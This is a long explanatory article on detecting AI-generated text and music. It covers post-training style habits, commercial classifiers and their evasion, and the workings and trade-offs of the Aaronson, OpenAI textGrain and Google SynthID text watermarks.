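Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across a huge range of human writing. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that human raters, or software trained on their ratings, score highly. Pangram, a company that sells AI detection, argues in a blog essay that this makes the prose worse. A base model can approximate almost any author, but training it to please raters pulls it toward one style they can all accept, which Pangram calls the "Annotator Consensus Dialect".

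Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect. In a common mathematical idealisation of this training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by *e*^(*r*/*k*), where *e* is the constant 2.718…, *r* is the answer's reward, and *k* controls how far the model may move from its starting point. If two answers were equally likely before training and one earns a reward 0.2 higher, then with a *k* of 0.1 that answer becomes *e*², or about seven times, as likely as the other. The same effect applies to every answer the model gives, so a turn of phrase that raters like only a little can end up almost everywhere in its writing.

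OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin" to a reward used in training. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word rose by 175%. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage this personality favoured answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked. The habit then spread to answers without the personality, partly because OpenAI reused the model's own outputs as training examples.

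OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and had the same habit, so the company added an instruction against it to Codex, its coding tool. A lab can remove a habit once it notices it and finds the cause, but the fix may come too late for a model already in training.

The reason AI writing contains so many em dashes is less certain. Freeburg suggests that models picked them up from markdown, a simple formatting code common in technical writing on the web, where dashes often mark boundaries between parts of a document. Raters then rewarded the tidy result. Other explanations are that models were trained on a lot of nineteenth-century literature, which is full of em dashes, or that raters think dashes sound educated.

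Freeburg compared a base version of Llama with its post-trained version. The base version produced four em dashes in about 8,000 words, and the post-trained version produced none. This is weak evidence for the markdown theory, which Freeburg admits is hard to test, because it can explain both high and low rates. But together with the differences between companies in the table, it supports the simpler claim that post-training determines how common em dashes are.

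Comparisons between base and post-trained models mostly agree that post-training makes text easier to recognise:

- *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) found that models trained to follow instructions write dense, noun-heavy prose even when someone asks for an informal style. Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* adds that the differences from human writing were largest in these models.
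- *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gave both kinds of model the same human-written openings to continue. Detectors flagged the post-trained models' continuations more often.
- *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) found that commercial detectors tend to take raw base-model text for human writing.

Base-model text still carries traces. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) tested a research detector called DivEye on versions of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model whose developers published every stage of its training. The detector was right 97.3% of the time on the base version and 100% of the time on some post-trained ones. The test used only 600 texts and one model family. Commercial detectors may do badly on base models partly because their makers have focused on assistants, which produce nearly all the AI text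 people encounter.

### Whether the habits will last

One view is that AI prose has stayed recognisable because developers had little reason to change it. Freeburg thinks a habit is easy to adjust once somebody has identified it, and the em dash is a good example. Druck suspects, without proof, that developers now test for the best-known habits and train models to avoid them. If that is right, a lab that tried hard to make its models sound human could probably remove most of what readers notice.

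Pangram's *When Will AI Become Undetectable?* (2026) argues that AI writing can be detected even when it fools most readers. The company compares detection to identifying an author. Even a 150-word text involves many choices about wording and sentence structure, and a model, like a person, makes them consistently. Since a model publishes far more than any person, a detector also has plenty of examples to learn from. Pangram's business depends on this argument being right, and the only test it reports in the essay is that its detector caught one short story by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model.

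Graphite's data give this argument some independent support. Druck defined a "tell" as any word, phrase or sentence pattern that was common enough to measure and that a model used at least twice as often as human writers. Astra had about 3,700 tells, slightly more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Eleven famous tells, including "delve", had weakened by 21% to 50% in every model family, but less famous ones had replaced them. Astra's overall word choice was further from human writing than that of the much older GPT-4.1. Newer Claude models had moved closer to human writing, though Opus 5.5 still had 2,548 tells.

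The same data show why detection takes constant work. Only 45% of the tells Druck found in Astra and Sol appeared in both, and 65% of all tells belonged to a single company's models. A detector trained on last year's models will catch some of this year's tells but not most of them. A teacher judging one essay also has less evidence than Graphite, which counted tells across thousands of articles and used one fixed prompt that didn't ask the models to sound human.

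Base models are harder for Pangram to detect. They too are single trained systems, so by the company's reasoning they should be just as identifiable. Yet *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (2026) found that Pangram's latest detector flagged few texts from the largest ones. DivEye's results suggest that training detectors on such text may solve the problem, at least for small models. A model seems to be identifiable in principle because it is a single system, but a detector still has to be trained on enough of its text.

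Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, weakens the comparison more. *When Detection Fails* (2025) reports that OpenAI models' tweets were completely detectable when the models were given only a topic. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on people's real tweets, the strongest detector's accuracy fell by nearly 30 percentage points, even though they had trained the detector on the same kind of text. Anyone who fine-tunes a model in effect gives it a new writing style, and the detection firm has no samples of it.

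### Classifiers and human readers

Modern commercial detectors are classifiers. They learn from large numbers of human and AI texts which combinations of features separate the two, rather than checking a list of suspicious words. They improve on the tools of 2023, such as the one OpenAI withdrew. The engineer's blog post *The revolt of the reader* (2026) reports only one user's experience, though the user is sceptical. It describes years of poor results with other methods, including asking chatbots to judge, and then a "huge leap" with Pangram 3, released in late 2025.

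Pangram claims 99.98% accuracy and a false positive rate between 0.01% and 0.16%, according to *Pangram AI detection software can be evaded*. If 10 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, the higher rate would lead to one or two false accusations and the lower rate usually to none. Both rates are far below the 1% that worried Srinivasan. But on a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, a false positive rate of 0.16% would limit accuracy to 99.92%, so the 99.98% and 0.16% figures can't both describe such a test. The results must depend on the kind of text, so a school would need the figures for student essays.

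Accuracy can also drop sharply when someone sets out to fool the detector. For Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*, a journalist found a weakness in Pangram and built 588 AI texts to exploit it. Pangram labelled 86% of them human. The test doesn't measure the error rate on ordinary text, but it shows that a detector with a very high average score can still miss most AI texts of a particular kind.

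"Humanizers" are services that reword AI text to get it past detectors. Pangram says it can recognise their output, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. The paraphrasing tests of 2023 showed that older tools were weak against rewording. These tools could also struggle when AI revised a human draft. Geng and Trotta had GPT-4o-mini rewrite real abstracts and ran both versions through Binoculars, a leading research detector. The scores hardly changed, although AI had gone over every sentence.

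The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (2026) notes that detectors give no reasons for their conclusions, so an accused student has nothing specific to answer. Human readers can give reasons, but most are poor judges. In *When Detection Fails*, ordinary readers classified tweets correctly 61% of the time with the original model and 54% with a fine-tuned one, while guessing would have scored about 50%. The clues that helped them with the original model misled them with the fine-tuned one. Practice makes a big difference. Geng and Trotta cite research by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), which found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing can recognise AI text accurately.

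In 2023 Liang and colleagues reported that AI-text detectors were biased against people writing in English as a second language. Many detectors at the time looked for predictable text, and writers with smaller vocabularies tend to write more predictably. That result doesn't show how a 2026 classifier performs. Detection companies should publish their false positive rates for second-language writers separately.

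Even unbiased detectors would not affect all researchers equally. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of 2025 papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers were AI-assisted, compared with 37% from mainly English-speaking countries. A perfectly accurate detector would therefore flag papers from the first group about twice as often. Many of these researchers were presumably using AI to translate or correct their own work, so a journal that penalised every flag would mostly be penalising people for needing help with English.

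### Regular patterns in AI music

AI music carries a different kind of unplanned trace, which comes from how the software builds the sound. Many generators first produce a compressed version of a track and then expand it into a full waveform. A common way to expand it is equivalent to inserting zeros between the existing values and smoothing the result with a filter the model has learned.

Inserting zeros copies the sound's frequency spectrum at regular intervals. Suppose the compressed signal has 11,025 values a second and the generator expands it to 44,100, the rate used on CDs. Any constant offset in the signal counts as a frequency of 0 hertz, and the expansion copies it to 11,025 and 22,050 hertz. A learned filter usually doesn't remove these copies completely, and the faint remnants show up as evenly spaced peaks in the spectrum.

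Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues at the French streaming service Deezer worked out the mathematics in a 2025 paper that later studies such as *Beyond Artifacts* (2026) cite. The peaks depend on the generator's design, not the music it was trained on, so tracks from the same generator share a pattern whatever their genre. Training on better music won't remove the peaks. Redesigning the expansion step could remove them, and processing the finished audio can shift or blur them.

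Researchers are working on both problems. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) aims to make detectors more robust, while *Beyond Artifacts* looks for signs of AI generation in the music itself. Tracks that combine human and AI parts are another problem, and *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) tries to estimate what proportion of a mix is AI-generated.

Deezer has used a detector on its service since January 2025. By April 2026 it was receiving 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day, or 44% of new music, according to a trade report cited in *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (2026). In July the company announced that the share had passed half for the first time. In October it reported nearly 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. Deezer labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, and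 they account for 1–3% of streams.

Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI music in 2025 were fraudulent. Fraudsters can upload large numbers of tracks and have bots play them to collect royalties. Deezer doesn't pay for the streams it identifies as fraud. All these figures leave out any AI music that the detector missed. Since January 2026, Deezer has also had a commercial reason to advertise the problem, because it sells its detection technology to others.

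Even so, unplanned traces are much better suited to platforms than to classrooms. Deezer can check every upload automatically and withhold money or promotion based on the result, without asking listeners to judge. In a survey that Deezer and the polling firm Ipsos published in November 2025, 97% of respondents couldn't tell AI music from human music.

### Keeping the habits on purpose

A developer could deliberately leave these traces in to help detection, and for music the case for doing so is fairly good. The spectral peaks are faint and most listeners evidently don't notice them, so keeping them does little harm to quality. Improving the generator might still remove them as a side effect, and the developer would then need to add a watermark to keep the music as easy to detect.

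Text is different because readers experience the trace directly, as repetitive or affected prose. *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing* (2025) found that the readability scores of preprint abstracts fell by 5.6% after ChatGPT's release, though AI may not be the only cause. Keeping these habits to make AI text detectable would give every honest user worse writing, and anyone who wanted to hide their use of AI could edit out the best-known signs in a few minutes. Even asking the model to avoid them has some effect. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini to avoid four notorious words, it used them less but didn't stop completely.

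If labs preserved a habit that AI shares with people, human writers would also have to keep avoiding it to escape suspicion. In May 2026, social media users accused Nike of using AI because of an em dash in a post about the tennis player Jannik Sinner (Drucker, 2026, *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?*). Franzen's article describes a presenter who stopped to explain that a person had typed the em dash on a slide. A keyed watermark avoids most of this problem because it creates no visible habit for human writers to avoid.

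Fixing bad prose is still different from training a model specifically to defeat detectors. A lab can stop its model from constantly mentioning goblins without testing each new version against the detector Pangram until it passes. If the lab promised not to train against detectors, its customers would lose almost nothing, since most of them want clear writing and don't care about a classifier's score. The promise would preserve the subtler patterns that classifiers rely on, at least in the models' default style. It wouldn't bind anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model. Outsiders would also find it hard to verify, because ordinary improvements to a model's style can make its writing harder to detect.

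## OpenAI's text watermark, from shelved project to EU-only release

OpenAI had a prototype of a keyed text watermark in 2022, the year it launched ChatGPT, but didn't release it. When the company began marking text in October 2026, it used a different method and made marking the default only in the European Union.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, designed the prototype during a two-year leave at OpenAI. In a November 2022 talk, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he guessed that essays by the company's models would earn at least a B in most courses, and expected students everywhere to be tempted to hand them in. He had considered other ways to detect such essays, but thought that classifiers weren't reliable enough and that a database of everything the model had written would raise privacy problems.

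### How Aaronson's scheme picks a word

A language model gives every candidate for the next token a probability, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's scheme keeps the probabilities and changes only the source of the randomness. In an interview on an AI safety research podcast (Filan, 2023), he described a function that uses the key and the last few tokens to produce a number between 0 and 1 for each candidate. The numbers look random without the key, but anyone who has it can recalculate them later.

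Call the number for candidate *i* *r*ᵢ and its probability *p*ᵢ. The model picks the candidate with the largest value of *r*ᵢ^(1/*p*ᵢ).

Suppose the next word will be "big" with probability 0.7 or "large" with probability 0.3. If the function gives "big" 0.5 and "large" 0.4, their scores are 0.5^(1/0.7) = 0.37 and 0.4^(1/0.3) = 0.05, so the model writes "big". The less likely word needs a much higher number to be chosen. With 0.9, "large" would have scored 0.70 and the model would have written it instead.

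Over many contexts, "big" still wins exactly 70% of the time. To see why, take any score *x* between 0 and 1. Candidate *j* scores below *x* when *r*ⱼ is below *x*^*p*ⱼ, which happens with probability *x*^*p*ⱼ. For candidate *i* to win with a score of *x*, all the others must score below *x*. Multiplying their probabilities gives *x*^(1 − *p*ᵢ), because the probabilities of all the candidates add up to 1. The probability density of candidate *i*'s own score at *x* is *p*ᵢ*x*^(*p*ᵢ − 1). The density for winning with a score of *x* is therefore

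*p*ᵢ*x*^(*p*ᵢ − 1) × *x*^(1 − *p*ᵢ) = *p*ᵢ.

The *x* cancels out, and adding up over all scores from 0 to 1 gives candidate *i* a total chance of *p*ᵢ, the same as without the watermark. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from late 2025, Aaronson recalls that people found this the most counterintuitive part. They expected a watermark to make the writing worse.

With the watermark, however, the model tends to give identical answers to identical prompts, because the same key and the same preceding tokens always produce the same numbers. Someone who asks for a second version of a poem may get the first one again.

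### How the detector adds up the evidence

The detector needs the key and the text, but not the prompt or the model. It recalculates *r* for each token in the passage and adds up −ln(1 − *r*). A token with an *r* of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, and one with an *r* of 0.99 adds 4.61. Marked text has a higher total because the model favoured tokens with a high *r*.

In unmarked text, *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each token adds an average of 1 to the score, with a standard deviation of 1. So a passage of 200 unmarked tokens scores about 200, with a standard deviation of √200, or about 14.

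Now suppose the model wrote the passage and had an even choice between two words at every step. It always picked the word with the higher random number, which adds 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 to the score on average. The passage scores about 300, 7 standard deviations above the score expected by chance. Fewer than one unmarked passage in 100 million would score that high.

The watermark signal is weaker in real text because often only one word fits. A word that the model was certain to choose adds 1 to the total on average, with or without the watermark. If 40 of the 200 tokens involve an even choice and the other 160 are certain, the expected total is 40 × 1.5 + 160 × 1 = 220.

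| Marked passage | Average total if unmarked | Average total if marked | Standard deviations above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, all even choices | 200 | 300 | 7.1 |
| 200 tokens, a fifth of them even choices | 200 | 220 | 1.4 |
| 800 tokens, a fifth of them even choices | 800 | 880 | 2.8 |

The second passage in the table looks unremarkable, because about one in twelve unmarked passages scores at least 1.4 standard deviations above average. An operator who wants a false positive rate of 1% must set the threshold at about 2.4 standard deviations, which catches only about one in six passages like this one. At 800 tokens the detector catches about two thirds, because quadrupling the length multiplies the signal by four but the random variation only by two.

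Entropy measures how much choice the model has about its next token. A choice among four equally likely words has more entropy than a choice between two, and its average contribution rises to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08. An operator can adjust the threshold and wait for longer passages, but can't give the model more choice of words than the subject allows.

### Why OpenAI held it back

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the watermark had been ready for about a year and that OpenAI's staff disagreed about whether to release it. According to internal documents described by the Journal, the watermark was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough text. That is plausible for a long essay that could be worded in many ways. But the figure doesn't show how long the text had to be or how often the detector flagged human writing, both of which a school would need to know.

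In a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But in a separate survey of ChatGPT users, 69% thought detection would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. The newsletter God of Prompt, summarising the Journal's reporting, lists false positives and competitive risk among the reasons for the delay.

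BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* lists two other worries: that people would find ways around the watermark, and that it would burden groups such as non-native English speakers more than others. Evasion was a real weakness, as Aaronson himself accepts that machine-translating an essay removes the mark.

The 2023 detectors were biased against predictable prose, so they wrongly flagged non-native speakers more often. A keyed watermark avoids that bias. But like any accurate detector, it would still flag non-native speakers more often if more of them use AI to polish or translate their own work.

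That is a good reason for schools to use a detector carefully, but a weaker reason to have no watermark. Without one, teachers turn to commercial classifiers or their own suspicions, and non-native speakers face the same stigma based on less reliable evidence.

### The cost of marking alone

The question that nearly 30% of users answered was about a company that marks its text while a competitor doesn't. Aaronson also says OpenAI feared customers would hate the idea and switch to a competing model.

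Suppose two equally good chatbots compete and neither has a watermark. If one company adds one, students who want to hide their use of AI have a reason to switch to the other chatbot, and so do honest users who fear a false accusation. The company loses customers, while most of the benefit goes to teachers, editors and others who may never pay it. If its rival already has a watermark, a company can attract the rival's unhappy users by not having one. Either way, a company that cares only about its number of users does better without a watermark. But if both companies added one together, neither would lose users to the other.

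Switching also makes the watermark less useful, because the first users to leave are likely to be the ones it was meant to catch. Teachers checking for ChatGPT's mark would find it in fewer essays, although students might be using AI as much as before.

A law that binds every large provider removes most of this problem, which is one of the better arguments for a rule like the one Knott and colleagues proposed. Some of the problem remains as long as people can download an open-weight model and run it without a watermark. It's also uncertain how much less people would use a watermarked product. People who tell a survey that they would use a product less don't always do so, especially when they can't see any difference in its text.

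By late 2026, Google was using a text watermark in Gemini, and Anthropic had begun marking Claude's text worldwide, saying that it had no durable way to limit the mark to one region. Outside the EU, OpenAI left its text unmarked, as it had once feared its rivals would. OpenAI would probably have lost fewer customers by watermarking worldwide than it would have in 2024, since two of its main competitors had accepted the same risk.

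### The October 2026 release

OpenAI announced its plans on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, presenting them as a response to the EU AI Act's marking rule. It described text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations and called its new watermark textGrain.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI would start watermarking text by default over the following weeks for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, on both free and paid plans. OpenAI didn't explain what made a user or an output eligible. Outside the EU, it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch", and said the regional approach would let it learn from real use.

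Businesses that use OpenAI's models through its API, the interface for building them into other software, could turn the watermark on from the day of the announcement. The option is available worldwide for some models but is off by default. OpenAI said this let customers decide how watermarking fits their own transparency obligations. Knott and colleagues wanted nearly the reverse, with the duty on the original developer. Under OpenAI's arrangement, a firm that uses the API to run a network of fake reviews has no reason to turn the watermark on.

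OpenAI restricts access to the detector. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reports that approved researchers and expert organisations can apply, and that OpenAI will decide case by case. A newsroom might qualify. The detector reports whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, but it doesn't identify the user or reveal the prompt. OpenAI cited the risk of false positives and missed watermarks as a reason for restricting access, although its image and audio checker is public.

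Teachers are therefore no better off unless their institution gets approval. Aaronson had already complained that Google was "stingy" with access to its detector, while his colleagues were "begging" him for a way to check students' essays.

Even an approved user can learn little from a negative result, because a student in Paris may receive marked text from ChatGPT while a student in London, using the same model, does not. A European editor who finds no OpenAI mark in an article from an American contributor therefore can't rule out ChatGPT.

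In November, *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) described textGrain as an option for API users that OpenAI was still introducing to Codex in the EU. OpenAI had also promised to release the technology as open source. It apparently hadn't done so by the time Dao and colleagues ran their tests, because the detector wasn't public and they had to rebuild it from the company's technical report.

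If OpenAI published its code, smaller developers could watermark their models' output without designing a method themselves, and researchers could test OpenAI's method without guessing at details. Publishing the code would not by itself let the public check for OpenAI's mark, because OpenAI could keep its key private.

### How textGrain works

Aaronson's scheme lets the key settle the whole choice of the next token. TextGrain lets it settle only part of the choice and leaves the rest to ordinary chance, so the same prompt can still produce different answers. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, give a mathematical account of the method, which works roughly as follows:

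1. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to divide the model's vocabulary into blocks. It also fills a table with random-looking numbers, with a row for each block and several columns.
2. It selects one column of the table at random, in a way that the detector can reconstruct.
3. It makes blocks with high numbers in that column more likely and the others less likely, within a limit called the entropy budget.
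4. The model draws the next token from these adjusted probabilities. Tokens in the same block keep their original odds relative to one another.

If one column makes a block more likely, others make it less likely by the same total amount, so averaged over the columns, every token keeps the probability that the model gave it. This property, which TextGrain shares with Aaronson's scheme, is the main reason to expect little effect on quality. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), quoting The Verge, reports that OpenAI's models had similar benchmark scores with and without the watermark.

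The entropy budget is a fraction, *β*, of the entropy in the model's choice. When *β* is 0, the key has no influence, so there is no watermark. A larger *β* gives the key more influence and leaves less to chance.

An even choice between two words in different blocks has 1 bit of entropy. Suppose the table has two columns, and the first shifts the odds to 80:20 and the second to 20:80. The average is still 50:50, but once the software has selected a column, the choice has only 0.72 bits left. The key has used up 0.28 bits, so the software needs a *β* of at least 0.28 to shift the odds that far. The model will still write the word that the key made less likely a fifth of the time, which weakens the watermark but keeps the writing varied.

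To check a passage, the detector looks up the table entry for each token, converts it to a number *Y* between 0 and 1, and adds up −ln(1 − *Y*). This is the same sum as in Aaronson's scheme, and unmarked text again averages 1 per token. If a sequence of preceding tokens repeats, the detector scores only the first occurrence, because repeats add no independent evidence.

### What the entropy budget costs

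Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that textGrain is harder to detect than Aaronson's scheme when the text is very predictable. Let *Δ* be the probability that the model picks a token other than the most likely one. As *Δ* falls, the evidence in each token shrinks roughly in proportion to *Δ*² for textGrain with a fixed number of columns, and roughly in proportion to *Δ* for Aaronson's scheme with the best possible detector. If *Δ* falls to a tenth of its value, a detector needs about a hundred times as much text to find textGrain's mark but about ten times as much to find Aaronson's.

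Editing weakens both schemes in the same way. If only half the tokens keep their connection to the key, the detector needs about four times as much text.

The advantage of Aaronson's scheme is smaller in practice than the theorem implies, because his simple sum isn't the best detector. With that sum, his scheme has essentially the same limit as textGrain. For textGrain with a fixed number of columns, the sum can detect the watermark wherever any detector using the same scores could, though it may need more text to reach a given error rate. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee designed another test that does better on this measure, and OpenAI could adopt it without changing how its models write.

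They also found that the mark was weaker because of the limited number of columns, not because some of the choice was left to chance. They constructed an artificial scheme that gives the key the same small share of the choice and is still detectable in cases where textGrain isn't. Adding columns to textGrain helps up to a point, but the software would have to fill and process a larger table for every token. All these results describe how the length of text needed for detection grows as the text gets more predictable or more heavily edited. They don't predict how many 400-token answers OpenAI's detector will catch.

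### OpenAI's test results

OpenAI's own tests do cover passages of that length. The company measured detection at a target false positive rate of 1%, first on unedited passages about psychology and then on passages in which it had replaced some words.

| Passage | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens | about 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens | about 95% |
| Editing test, 400 tokens, no words replaced | 92% |
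| Editing test, 400 tokens, 10% of words replaced | 66% |
| Editing test, 400 tokens, 25% of words replaced | 17% |

Detecting 80% of 200-token passages, about 150 words each, is a good result for a watermark that readers can't see. But if every passage carried equally strong evidence, doubling the length should have raised the rate to about 98%. It reached only 95%, which suggests that some passages offered much less choice of words than others and stayed hard to detect when they got longer.

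OpenAI said that detection was "substantially lower" for text such as mathematics, where the model had less flexibility in its wording. This is consistent with the example in which only a fifth of the tokens were free to vary. A school might be able to check history essays with such a tool, but probably not math problem sets.

According to Dao and colleagues, textGrain uses the four preceding tokens to calculate its numbers, so replacing one token also spoils the evidence in the next four. This explains the steep fall after editing. If someone replaces 10% of tokens at random, the chance that a given token and the four before it are all unchanged is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With 25% replaced, it is 0.75⁵, or 24%. These percentages are approximate because OpenAI counted words instead of tokens, but they show how changing a quarter of the words can destroy most of the mark.

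A shorter context would make the mark more robust to editing, but Dao and colleagues warn that it would also make some keys more likely to flag human writing, because short sequences of words recur often. OpenAI had to choose between missing more edited text and making more false accusations, and a four-token context favours avoiding false accusations.

The company also said that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tested, including the Google method that Anthropic uses. It gave no figures for those comparisons, according to Rijo. It acknowledged that strong results in ideal conditions didn't guarantee reliable detection in everyday use.

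OpenAI's caution about giving teachers the detector makes sense. If only one essay in a hundred were AI-written, and the detector caught 80% of AI-written essays but also flagged 1% of human-written ones, more than half of the flagged essays would be human-written.

### Whether 1% means 1%

OpenAI's actual false positive rate may differ from its target. Most watermarks guarantee a false positive rate on average over all possible keys, but a company normally uses one key for everything. Dao and colleagues give an example in which nine tenths of keys never flag human writing and the rest flag 10% of it. The average is 1%, but a company that picked one of the bad keys would wrongly flag one human text in ten.

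To find out how much this matters, they tested 1,000 random keys with each of several watermarks on collections of up to 10,000 unmarked passages, including web pages and computer code. They called a key bad if it flagged more than 1.5% of a collection when the target was 1%.

A reconstruction of textGrain flagged 1.00% of texts on average, as the theory predicts. On its worst collection, 4.5% of its keys were bad, compared with 14.7% for Aaronson's scheme on its own worst collection. On several collections, some textGrain keys flagged more than twice the target rate. OpenAI probably has a reasonable key, but outsiders can't check, and the reconstruction tested may differ from the real detector.

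Some keys work badly because human writing is repetitive. When a context such as a common phrase appears in thousands of documents, the key assigns the same number to the same next word every time. If those numbers happen to be high, the detector keeps finding evidence of a watermark in text that people wrote. Sequences of four tokens recur less often than single words, which helps textGrain in ordinary prose, but they still recur in computer code, which is full of standard snippets.

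Code is a poor fit for textGrain, although Codex is one of the first products to use it. The model often has little choice about the next token in a program, so the detector will miss more watermarked code. Code is also repetitive, which makes an unlucky key more likely to flag code that a person wrote.

OpenAI could test a key on a large sample of human writing before using it, but Dao and colleagues' results suggest that this would be of limited help. With textGrain, a key's false positive rate on one kind of text hardly predicts its rate on another, so a key with few false positives on news articles might still have many on code.

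They prefer to require much stronger evidence before flagging a text. To keep the overall risk to 1%, they would set the detector's nominal false positive rate at 0.0025%. If the average rate over all keys is no higher than that, at most 0.5% of keys can have a rate above 0.5%, because a larger share would push the average above 0.0025%. The chance of picking one of those keys, plus the chance that any other key falsely flags a text, is then at most 1%. This works for any kind of human text, so the company doesn't need to predict what people will submit.

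The rebuilt textGrain caught 99.9% of marked 1,000-token passages (about 750 words) at both the ordinary threshold and the stricter one. For full-length essays that nobody has edited, the stricter threshold would therefore give much better protection against false accusations while missing almost no additional AI-written work. Short passages usually contain too little evidence to reach that threshold. Starting from OpenAI's 80% detection rate at 200 tokens, a rough calculation with a normal curve puts detection at the stricter threshold at about one in five or less. A school that wanted to avoid false accusations could use such a detector on term papers, but the detector would miss most single-paragraph answers written by AI.

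## Claude's watermark and the reaction to it

OpenAI limited its default text watermark to the EU, while Anthropic began marking everything its newer models write, in every country. It chose a method that Google had used in its Gemini chatbot since 2024 with hardly any public argument, but Anthropic's announcement in August 2026 led to protests, cancelled subscriptions and a popular removal tool, almost certainly before Claude had written any marked text.

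### How the tournament picks a word

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's method, SynthID-Text. Like Aaronson's scheme, SynthID-Text uses a key and the last few tokens (four in Google's experiments) to influence a choice the model would otherwise make at random. Unlike Aaronson's scheme, it has the candidate words compete in a knockout tournament.

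Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, goes through a small example in the lecture *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*. The model has to continue "The weather today is cold and", and four words are possible. Three scoring functions, which depend on the key and the preceding words, each give every candidate a 0 or a 1.

| Candidate | Model's probability | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 |
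|---|---|---|---|---|
| gray | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| overcast | 30% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| gloomy | 15% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cloudy | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The software draws eight entrants according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word can enter several times. In this case it draws "gray" four times, "overcast" twice and the others once each. It then pairs them off:

1. Function 1 decides the opening matches. "Gray" beats "overcast" by 1 to 0. "Cloudy" ties with "gray" and "gloomy" ties with "overcast", so the software picks those winners at random, and "cloudy" and "overcast" go through. The last match is "gray" against "gray".
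2. Function 2 decides the semi-finals. "Cloudy" and "gray" tie at 0, and "gray" goes through at random. "Overcast" beats the other "gray" by 1 to 0.
3. Function 3 decides the final. "Gray" beats "overcast" by 1 to 0, so the model writes "gray".

To check a passage, the detector recalculates the functions for every token and averages the scores. Unmarked text should average 1.5 out of 3, because each function is as likely to give a 0 as a 1. Marked text averages more, because high-scoring words win more of their matches. Google used 30 functions in most of its experiments. Each extra round adds less evidence than the one before, because earlier rounds have already narrowed the model's choice of words.

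The tournament doesn't favour any word in the long run. Suppose a word has probability *p* and scores *g* in a round, and *G* is the average score of all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. A word that scores 1 beats every word that scores 0, and wins half its ties. Its probability after the round works out as

*p*(1 + *g* − *G*).

In the first round, *G* is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, so the probability of "gray" rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 1.45 = 0.725. If the key had reversed all four scores, *G* would have been 0.45 and the probability would have fallen to 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275. The key is equally likely to produce either set of scores, and 0.725 and 0.275 average to 0.5. Every possible set of scores has an equally likely opposite, so the average probability across all sets is still 0.5.

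This works only when each match compares two words. Google also designed a version with more words per match, which leaves a stronger mark but changes the model's probabilities. It didn't use that version in Gemini.

### Google's test on Gemini users

Google tested the watermark on real users before adopting it. It sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared how often people clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Over about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Both differences favoured the watermarked model but were small enough to be chance.

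Dathathri and colleagues also had people compare a small open-weight Google model's watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions. The raters had no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Watermarking slowed the model by 0.57%, or less than a tenth of a millisecond per token.

A test on 20 million responses is strong evidence that the watermark doesn't make answers worse in general. It is weaker evidence about subtle changes in style, since a reader who gets "overcast" instead of "gray" is unlikely to press either rating button. It also can't detect a loss of variety, because people rated one answer at a time.

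### From the August announcement to 19 marked models

Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI content in July 2026, one of about 190 signatories. The EU's marking rule took effect on 2 August, and Anthropic updated its help pages about a week later. On 11 August, *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that every Claude model launched from 2 August onward would mark its text worldwide. Older models would follow, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* gave their legal deadline as 2 December.

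Anthropic applies the watermark in the model itself, so it appears whether people use the Claude app, the company's coding tool, the API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The company lists no setting for turning it off, whereas OpenAI's API customers get a mark only if they ask for one.

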